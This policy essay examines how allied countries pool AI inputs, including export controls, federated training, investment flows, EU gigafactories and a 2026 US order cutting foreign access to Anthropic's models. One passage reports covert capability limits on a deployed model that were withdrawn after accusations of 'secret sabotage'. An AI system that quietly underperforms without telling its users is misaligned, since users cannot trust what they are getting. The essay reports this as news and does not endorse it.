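Military technology that isn't secret can still need an American export licence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover blueprints, software and other technical data as well as weapons. The US State Department created an exemption for AUKUS through an interim rule in August 2024 and later issued a final rule. Approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States can exchange most such technology without a licence as long as it stays within the three countries, according to the Federal Register. More than 700 Australian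 and British organisations are approved, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*.

The AUKUS exemption has sped up exports that used to wait months for a licence, but it does not cover anything on the Excluded Technology List. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) quotes Tom Corben, an Australian defence researcher, who said this "exemption from the exemption" covered many of the most relevant technologies. It also reports that industry groups have asked for a shorter list. Arms control treaties make some items harder to remove.

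The State Department reported that only 18% of the licence requests it received over three months were ineligible for the exemption because of the list, according to DLA Piper (2026). This seems to count against Corben's view. But the figure counts every request equally, so a hundred orders for spare parts outweigh one for submarine technology. It also leaves out exports that companies made under the exemption without asking for a licence. Corben could therefore be right about the technologies that matter most, even if the list affects a small share of trade.

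Approved organisations still face other obstacles. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* warns that one government could suspend the licence-free arrangement, and calls for common industrial security standards. The exemption also covers only the three countries, so an Australian company that wanted to bring a Japanese partner into an AUKUS project would need a licence for any controlled American data it passed on.

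Governments can still pool sensitive data for a specific purpose. In December 2023 the AUKUS defence ministers announced that their maritime patrol aircraft would use shared AI algorithms to process data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Pooling this data required a dedicated agreement among three very close allies, and would be much harder for a coalition of 15.

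### Federated training

Federated training lets several organisations train one model without handing over their records. A hospital in Munich and one in Boston could do it as follows:

1. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans.
3. Both send the changed parameters back and keep the scans.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to the hospital with more scans, and sends out the new model for another round.

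If hospital k has n_k of the n scans and ends a round with parameters θ_k, the new model is

θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) × θ_k

If Munich has 9,000 scans and Boston has 1,000, a parameter that ends up at 2.0 in Munich and 3.0 in Boston is averaged, weighted by the number of scans, to 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. DiLoCo, the method for training across distant data centres, works in much the same way, though its aim was to send less over a slow link rather than to keep the records where they are.

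Federated training seems to lose little accuracy, at least in medical imaging. Sheller, Edwards, Reina and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, divided brain scans among ten institutions and found that federated training reached 99% of the model quality achieved with pooled data. This 1% difference is about the most direct measurement of an integration loss available for any AI input. But the scans came from an existing research collection that specialists had already put into a common format.

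In a much larger project that crossed real borders, Pati, Baid, Edwards and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. They report in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* that it was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target than a model trained on public data from 231 patients. The comparison shows how much the extra patients helped, but not how the model would have compared with one trained on all the scans in a single place, because nobody could gather them there.

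Each site needs its own computers and technical staff, and all sites must label their data the same way. No participant can inspect the others' records, so one careless or hostile site can spoil the shared model. The parameters can also leak information. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that sites send, and European data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Engineers can combine the updates in encrypted form or add random noise, but noise makes the model less accurate.

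Federated training solves only part of the problem for classified data. The documents stay in their home country, but the finished model still contains information learned from them, so an agency that insists on originator control might demand a veto over who uses the model.

### How much is lost?

For a general-purpose model, probably very little. Web text makes up most of the training data, and any ally can already download it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated that the part of a model's error that depends on the amount of data shrinks in proportion to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. If legal barriers kept out text that would have added 5% to the total, removing them would reduce this part of the error by

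1 − 1.05^−0.28 ≈ 1.4%

Text of unusually high quality, or in a language with little text on the web, would help more than this average. AI companies also learn from private records of how people use their products. OpenAI doesn't share these records with Google because the two compete, and removing borders would not change that.

The loss can be much larger for specialised models, where each ally may have only a small part of the relevant data. A country with 200 patients who have a rare tumour can't replace the thousands of cases it lacks with more web text. Medical researchers can recover much of this loss with federated training and secure computing environments, though this adds some work and delay.

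Defence data has fewer substitutes. If three navies have each recorded a new Chinese submarine twice, a model trained on all six recordings could be much better at recognising it than one trained on two, and no navy can buy the recordings it lacks. This may be the data the coalition would most need in a conflict with China, but originator control and the Excluded Technology List restrict it more tightly than any other kind.

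## Does money go where a coalition needs it?

Money can cross a border in seconds and buy most other AI inputs, though a navy can't buy the submarine recordings it lacks. People therefore often call capital the most mobile input. This is largely true of private investors' money, but governments rarely spend theirs abroad unless another government demands it.

### Where private investment goes

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts venture capital, private equity and similar investment in AI companies by the place where the companies are:

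| Companies in | Private AI investment, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | 639 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 161 |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 79 |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 59 |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | 56 |

American companies received 83% of the world total. Europe had a third as many newly funded companies as the United States but received only a fourteenth as much money, so it seems to lack mainly very large investments. The Chinese figure leaves out state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

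The table lists investment by the country that receives it, so the allies' low figures don't mean that their investors lack money. Japan's SoftBank invested about $30 billion in OpenAI in 2025, roughly 27 times all the private AI investment in Japan. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Ontario teachers' pension fund and the Scottish firm Baillie Gifford have bought shares in Anthropic. A 2024 report for the EU by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, estimated that about €300 billion of Europeans' savings goes abroad every year, mostly to the United States.

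Some money flows the other way. Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India and $30 billion for its operations in Britain. The resulting data centres, like the one in Dublin, are in the host country but belong to an American company.

The money is just as concentrated inside the United States, where it crosses no national borders, which suggests that borders alone don't explain Europe's small share. California received $218 billion, over three quarters of the national total, and more than half of the states received less than $100 million each.

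### Why mobile money collects in one country

Investors look for the highest return, which depends on inputs that are harder to move, such as researchers and powered sites. Suppose a country has capital K and a quantity Z of immobile inputs, and that

output = T × K^a × Z^(1−a)

where T measures how much the country gets out of a given set of inputs. Investors will move money between two countries until an extra dollar earns the same in both. At that point, each country's capital per unit of immobile inputs is proportional to

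T^(1/(1−a))

If a is two thirds, about the weight Ho and Whitfill gave compute, the exponent is 3. A country that gets 20% more out of the same inputs then attracts 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times as much capital per unit of immobile inputs. If two allies had identical researchers and sites, the one with this advantage would get 63% of the money and the other 37%. With a 50% advantage, the split would be 77% to 23%. Small advantages, such as faster grid connections or investors who already know the local companies, can therefore cause large differences in investment.

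In the model, this concentration gives the coalition the highest total output, so it is not an integration loss. But nearly all the capacity ends up under one government, and the others get shares in the profits instead. SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, but that does not reserve 11% of OpenAI's compute for Japan. This hardly matters if the coalition means the allies acting together and the American government is willing to act with them. If they disagree, though, a Japanese investor can't turn its money back into chips in Japan.

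### The Japanese and South Korean pledges

In their 2025 trade agreements with the United States, Japan also pledged to send it $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion. In return, South Korea got a general tariff of 15% instead of 25%, and $150 billion of its pledge is for shipbuilding, according to The Korea Times' *1st US project under tariff pact nears finish line* (2026). The other $200 billion is to be cash, at most $20 billion a year, so paying it will take at least ten years.

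The American president chooses the projects, on the advice of a committee chaired by the Commerce Secretary. Under the agreement with Japan, the two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States keeps 90%. South Korea accepted a similar split. Few private investors would agree to these terms, so the pledges are closer to a payment for market access and are weak evidence that capital moves freely.

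*Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that South Korea had paid $2.4 billion by early October 2026. That is 0.7% of the $350 billion it pledged to invest in the United States, but more than South Korea's total private AI investment in 2025. The state corporation that manages the money started work only in June, according to *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge* (CNA, 2026). *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* (Nam, 2026) reports that the first project then stalled because the two sides disagreed about cost increases and ownership.

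The project is a gas power plant in Encinal, Texas, meant to supply AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts its cost at $22.3 billion and its capacity at 6,472 megawatts. The plant is due to start operating in 2029 and reach full capacity in 2032. For comparison, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that all of Europe's AI data centres together will reach about 2,000 megawatts by the end of 2026.

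Japan's first three projects, announced in February 2026, were worth $36 billion, including $33 billion for a gas power plant in Ohio. Japan finances the projects largely through state-backed loans and guarantees, so the cash that has changed hands is much less than these project values. AI and chips should feature heavily in the third round, according to *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026).

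So far the pledges are going mainly into electricity, which is one of the coalition's shortages. But gas turbines are so scarce that money alone isn't enough to build a power plant. The most useful part of the Korean deal may be that the United States intends to let Korean companies supply turbines to similar projects, since this would add a manufacturer as well as a buyer.

South Korea still faced pressure after the payment. Ko reports that President Trump threatened to double tariffs unless the country also joined a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. At home, lawmakers from both the governing and opposition parties questioned the corporation's risk management. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea-US Strategic Investment Corp. grilled over risk management* that the corporation had transferred the $2.4 billion before holding the required meeting of its risk committee and had filled only 32 of its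 50 posts.

The EU's trade deal mentions $600 billion of European investment in the United States by the end of 2028. The European Commission can't order companies to invest, so this figure is a forecast.

### Screening of allied investors

Even a willing investor may need a government's permission. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review any foreign takeover of an American company. It can also review a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the reviews of small stakes, but investors from Japan, South Korea and the EU are not.

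In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied countries, provided they limit their ties to China. The Treasury has been developing it as the Known Investor Program, which collects information about frequent investors in advance to shorten reviews. A fast track does more to reduce paperwork than to overcome political opposition. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023, President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and Trump allowed it in June only after the company gave the government a special share with veto rights.

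Britain requires buyers of any nationality, including British ones, to report stakes above 25% in companies working in AI or 16 other sensitive sectors. Officials call in only about one case in twenty for closer review. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory in all member states for investments in areas such as AI and semiconductors. These rules do little to stop purchases of small stakes, which make up most allied investment in American AI. It would be much harder for an ally to gain control of an American AI company.

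### What governments attach to their money

Public money is a small part of AI funding in the United States. The federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is less than American AI companies received from private investors in an average month of 2025. Companies in allied countries attract far less private money, so they depend more on governments, which usually want public money spent at home.

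Some programmes only make foreign inputs more expensive. A Canadian fund for small companies covers two thirds of the cost of renting compute from Canadian providers, but half if the provider is foreign. The company pays the rest, so a Canadian provider can charge up to 50% more than a foreign one without costing the company more. Other programmes exclude foreign inputs altogether. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its competition to build a national AI model because its entry reused part of a Chinese model. The competition required original work, so reusing part of an ally's model would presumably have disqualified Naver too.

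National programmes can still achieve a lot with limited resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites government figures according to which South Korea had eight models on Epoch AI's list of "notable" models for 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. But the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, and a count of models doesn't show whether eight small ones were more useful than one big one would have been.

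### The EU's gigafactories

The EU is trying to combine public money across borders, which makes its AI gigafactories a good test of how far governments will go. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for these very large data centres. It opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, and has since moved the deadline several times:

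| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Commission announces InvestAI |
| Early 2026 | EU adopts the legal basis for gigafactories |
| 30 July 2026 | Tender opens, with bids due on 12 November |
| 22 October 2026 | News of an extension to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | Deadline for the first group of sites moves to 4 February 2027 |
| Late November 2026 | Deadline for the second group moves to 30 December |
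| Early 2027 | Commission expects to choose the winners |
| Within 18 months of selection | Sites should begin operating |

If this schedule holds, the sites will open in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement. In Carnegie's model, an American developer that already has its permits needs two years.

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in all. If they were Rubin chips like Noetra's, 600,000 would equal about 5.4 million H100s, or 12% of the world's AI compute in July 2026. But if that total doubles every year, they would make up only about 2.5% of it by late 2028, or somewhat more if the operators buy newer chips.

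The budget looks small too. The EU hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract €20 billion from private investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, and at that rate they would spend €30 billion in about 18 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American companies are spending partly in Europe, and not only on AI. But most of the European money is also uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion from its current budget, and another €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027.

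The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, and none of the public money pays for construction directly. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. For equipment costing €3 billion, the EU could promise up to €510 million, and the states would add at least as much. The operator would still have to raise all the money to build the site, but it could show lenders a guaranteed customer.

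### Why it has taken so long

Competition between member states explains part of the delay. Brookings argues that they compete over where compute will go, whose company will lead and who will pay. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the number of planned sites rose to seven after strong interest in the first round, and the organisers expect them to be in at least seven countries. Having more sites makes it easier to satisfy governments but leaves less money for each one.

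Eighteen states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. But EuroHPC JU, which runs the tender, explains in its guidance that a state's commitment supports a gigafactory on its own territory. As with other coalition totals, the sum of the pledges can therefore exceed the usable money. If each of the 18 states pledged €300 million, the total would be €5.4 billion. If only seven of them got a site and the others paid nothing, €2.1 billion would be usable.

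National budgets have caused the best-documented delay. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the first group's deadline was moved to February to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the second group's deadline was extended to give bidders more time. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked the October extension to a lack of bids, but companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids alone doesn't prove they had lost interest.

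The EU's unanimity rules threaten the next stage more than they explain the delay so far. Adopting the legal basis took most of a year even though it did not require unanimity. Governments must agree unanimously on the next long-term budget, which is supposed to supply most of the EU's share, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A single government could therefore delay the expansion of sites in seven other countries. Common borrowing would avoid some of this risk, but Brookings expects legal challenges, and every member state would also have to ratify new EU revenue to repay the debt.

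Europe's fragmented capital markets make the private €20 billion harder to raise. Each country has its own insolvency and tax rules, so an investor in Madrid has to learn Germany's before lending to a data centre there. But by Letta's estimate, the savings that leave Europe each year are fifteen times that amount, so Europe has enough money. Investors may be putting it elsewhere because they doubt that gigafactories will find enough customers.

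This doubt seems reasonable given the tender's terms. According to Open Future, the tender allows large foreign cloud companies to be main customers in the early years, and the services they offer from the sites may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore fill data centres that Europe subsidised to become less dependent on them. That would be a setback for the sovereignty policy, but the coalition would still have use of the chips.

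### The case for spending at home

A coalition that only wanted the most compute for its money would have little reason to build gigafactories. While chips are scarce, a new data centre in Europe mostly uses chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In the more ambitious scenario from Europe 2031, Europe's share of the world's AI compute in 2031 rises from 5% to 15%, but the American share falls by about nine percentage points, so their combined share rises by only about one point.

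European governments have other reasons to want their own data centres, including resilience against American decisions as well as Chinese ones. When the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners off its newest models, the company had to suspend them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. A country with its own data centres could have switched to an openly available model, even if a worse one.

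Governments also want bargaining power. Shelton (2026), in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*, describes the plan as a bid for independence from non-European governments. The gigafactories would give Europe only part of that independence, because the Commission has signed letters of intent for the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the hardware. As with Noetra's cluster, Washington would have more power over new deliveries than over chips already running, so owning the chips strengthens Europe's position more in a dispute that lasts months than in one that lasts years.

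The most practical argument for spending at home is that voters have to agree to pay. South Korean politicians are arguing over $2.4 billion for a power plant in Texas, whereas a domestic data centre creates local jobs and gives ministers a project they can show voters. Most of the 18 European governments would probably not have offered their share for a site in another country, even though a single site might use €10 billion better than seven. The seven sites should therefore be compared with a smaller pooled project, or with no project at all.

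### When duplication is worth paying for

A second project is insurance only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Suppose each of two data centres has a 5% chance of being unusable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If four of the five percentage points of risk come from something that would stop both data centres, such as a ban on software they share, the chance of losing both is about 4%. The second data centre then removes only a fifth of the risk. Having two European gigafactories protects against a local power cut or a hostile national government, but much less against a halt in American chip exports. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy reserves of advanced chips. Reserves would help if exports stopped, but stored chips lose value every year without computing anything. It would usually be better to install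 them and agree in advance whose work takes priority in a crisis.

Duplication is a bigger problem when the work depends on scale. Seven sites can easily divide up inference and small experiments, but a frontier model trained at one site can use at most a sixth of the 600,000 chips, unless engineers can link the sites with methods like DiLoCo. The tender allows sites spread over several countries, but nothing requires the seven winners to work together.

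Brookings proposes that allies share large training runs, research on general-purpose models, testing and some datasets, and keep applications and local languages national. That split seems about right. If ten governments each pay for a mediocre general-purpose model, they mostly waste their money, particularly when companies can download better Chinese models for almost nothing. But each government does benefit from keeping enough compute to run its hospitals, power grid and armed forces for a year without American help, because a bigger shared project in Texas can't provide that independence.

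## If allies can buy finished AI services, does it matter where the inputs are?

A hospital in Lyon can use a model that runs in Texas without owning a chip or employing an AI researcher. If every ally can do the same, it may hardly matter that chip factories, power stations and people stay where they are, because allies can import the finished service instead. If this objection holds, it would undo most of the case for discounting coalition totals.

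### Mundell's argument

Economists worked out the logic long before AI. Bertil Ohlin thought that countries trade because they have inputs in different proportions, and wrote that "the mobility of goods to some extent compensates" for inputs that can't move (quoted in Samuelson 1948). Samuelson worked out conditions under which trade compensates completely. In 1957 Robert Mundell showed that the argument also works in reverse. If a tariff stops the goods, inputs that are free to move can take their place. *Technology, Trade and Factor Mobility* explains that when the conditions hold, it makes no difference which country production takes place in.

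In the earlier model, country A has 80 units of compute and 50 of talent, and country B has 10 and 50. Suppose they make two products, model services and the applications that people build on them. A unit of model services takes 8 units of compute and 5 of talent, a unit of applications takes 1 and 5, and customers want equal amounts of each product.

| | Model services | Applications | Complete pairs |
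|---|---|---|---|
| No trade: A makes both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No trade: B makes both | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trade: A makes services, B makes applications | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All inputs pooled in one country | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without trade, the two countries produce 39% less than they could together. Trade eliminates this loss without any chips or researchers moving.

The result holds only if the countries' mixes of inputs are not too different. If B had only 5 units of compute and A had 85, B could make just 5 applications, half its talent would be idle, and the two would produce 7.5 pairs instead of 10. B could solve this by renting compute from A, but then it would depend on A for two services.

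Specialising also makes B more vulnerable. If A stopped selling model services after both countries had specialised, B would have ten applications and no models to run them on. It would need time to recover even the 1.1 pairs it could make alone.

Mundell's result also assumes that both countries have the same technology and that large producers have no advantage over small ones. James Markusen later changed such assumptions one at a time in five models. *Substitution in Markusen's classic trade and factor movement complementarity models* summarises his finding that in each case trade and the movement of inputs became complements, so freeing one increased the other. Svensson (1982) concluded in *Factor Trade and Goods Trade* that they can be either substitutes or complements. At least these two assumptions fail for AI, because the leading American labs have methods that others lack and large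 projects seem to have advantages over small ones. A researcher in Warsaw who can rent the best American model may still get more done in California.

Trade in AI services can therefore replace some movement of inputs, but theory doesn't guarantee that it will. An ally can rely on it only if access is open, the price is reasonably stable, sellers don't ration the service, and using a model is enough for the ally's purpose.

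### Price, rationing and use

Price is the smallest problem at present. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's best public model, a fifth less than for the previous version. Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, regards price rises as the mildest of three risks to an importer. They are much like what a difficult software company does, and a customer who can easily switch suppliers has little to fear from them.

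His second risk is that sellers restrict supply, which has happened on a small scale. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits for paying users because it was short of computing capacity, and by May it had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent some, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Anthropic also planned to remove its best model from its subscriptions but later decided against it, a change that Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes to competition from OpenAI.

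Such limits don't put allies at a disadvantage as long as they apply equally to customers in Ohio and Osaka. In a severe shortage, though, a company or its government might put domestic users first. An ally couldn't prepare for this by building a reserve, as it can with oil, because AI services can't be stored.

The last condition, that using the service is enough, depends on what the ally wants to do. A bank can answer customers' questions with a finished service, but an ally that wants to build its own models needs more, and sellers have reasons not to help. The leading American labs' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Customers also can't always tell whether they are getting a rented model's full capability. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew hidden limits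 on what its new model would do, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

That leaves open access, which most allied users took for granted until the same month.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

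Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed one. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

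The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and feared that people could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, later defended the curbs as a way to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

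Others doubted that foreign users were the main concern. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. AI Frontiers called it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because that was the tool it had.

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June a second letter exempted selected partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model this way, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

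The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July.

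### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally apply to something that changes hands, such as a chip, a blueprint or the technical knowledge an engineer picks up at work. Someone who uses a model over a network receives only its answers. The Commerce Department's opinions that renting computing power was not an export also applied to software in the cloud, as long as the user did not get the technology or source code behind it. Those opinions were still on its website when it sent the June letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis that identifies several ways in which the letter broke new ground:

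- It treated access to a model over a network as a "release" of controlled technology.
- It seemed to treat the model itself as that technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights.
- It relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill is some evidence that the department lacks this power now, since it would otherwise seem unnecessary. But it is not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute over whether it exists.

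Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls less than a week after news of the case appeared, which may leave the court with little to decide.

The November 2026 rule on chips doesn't settle the question either. It limits remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips, without having to classify remote use as an export. The department imposed the June order through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department can still send such letters, so an allied government can't look up in a published regulation which models might be affected next. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds, which would at least give developers and their foreign customers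 some warning.

### London, Paris and Brussels

The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a member of parliament, complained that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated this as a defence issue, since the most capable models are now used in drones and cyber security. At about the same time, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

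French politicians reacted more sharply. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Several French leaders wanted the government to speed up support for Mistral, the EU's most credible developer of frontier models.

The European Commission was more restrained. Two days after the order, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then raised access with Washington, since Anthropic could no longer decide it alone. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

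Mundell's reverse case would predict roughly this response. A barrier to trade in a service makes it more attractive to import the inputs and produce the service at home. But the main input here is advanced chips, which the Commerce Department also licenses, so an ally that replaces American models with American chips is protected only in a short dispute.

### What has happened to allied access since

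Ordinary users have regained the access they lost, and allied companies can again buy Anthropic's best public model directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

Access to the more sensitive models has recovered slowly. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Only on 10 September did the Commission confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5, and that OpenAI had also given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AI security institute received, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The negotiations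 were already difficult before the order, so the order explains only part of the delay.

Governments have also become more involved in deciding who gets new models. At Washington's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun choosing which companies and institutions could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews.com as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

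The European Commission and ENISA are preparing a plan for "structured access" to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The EU also sent a delegation to Washington in the summer to arrange a regular dialogue on technology. Both steps might speed up future negotiations, but neither prevents another order.

### How much do 18 days matter?

For most businesses the interruption cost very little. Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors were still available, and AI Frontiers judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5. Suppose a company's second choice was 90% as useful as Fable 5. The interruption then cost it

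0.10 × 18/365 ≈ 0.5%

of the benefit it would get from the model in a year. If the ban had lasted the whole year, it would have cost 10%, and more if Anthropic had gone on improving the model while the alternatives stood still.

There was also good reason to expect the ban to end quickly, because American labs depend on foreign researchers. A week into the ban, AI Frontiers argued that keeping the controls would amount to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. The outcome seems to support this argument. But the exemption of 26 June weakened it for the future, because restoring access only for Anthropic's foreign employees showed that the government could protect American research without lifting the ban for customers in allied countries.

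A second protection may also be disappearing. The order hurt Americans as much as Europeans because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users next time, the government could cut them off with much less harm to Americans, and there would be less domestic pressure to end the ban.

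The speed of the restoration is therefore a weaker guide to the next case than it seems. The episode is weak evidence that Washington wants to keep allies away from American models, since the motive was unclear and the ban was short, but it is much better evidence that Washington can cut them off within hours and that a close ally's request may not change its mind. On the first day of a ban, an importer doesn't know whether it will last 18 days or a year, yet it has to decide at once whether to wait or start moving its work to another supplier.

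### Who can take a model away?

An ally's exposure depends on where the model runs and on who holds the weights:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the ally from using it | What the ally must have |
|---|---|---|
| American model in an American data centre | The developer, the cloud company or the US government | A network connection |
| American model in an American company's data centre on the ally's soil | The same three, and the ally's own government | A network connection and a site |
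| Licensed weights on servers the ally controls | Nobody at once, but the developer can withhold updates or end the licence | Chips, staff and a willing developer |
| Open weights that the ally has downloaded | Nobody | Chips and staff |

Moving the servers closer to the user does not by itself protect access. The June order covered foreign users everywhere, so a French hospital would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had run in Dublin. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services, but a court case would probably take longer than the June ban did.

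Holding the weights helps much more, because the ally can keep running the model after a ban. It is also harder to arrange, because frontier labs rarely let their best weights out of their control. One partial solution is Google's, which offers some Gemini models on isolated servers in customers' own data centres. Leicht recommends that governments build secure data centres for national security applications and negotiate matching contracts with developers.

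Open-weight models are the only kind that no foreign government can switch off. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and American export law generally doesn't cover published technology. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. AI Frontiers puts them only months behind, Leicht says they are usually a generation behind, and RUSI questions the data used for such estimates. RUSI adds that closed models keep an advantage in the most demanding cyber work, the use that started the June dispute.

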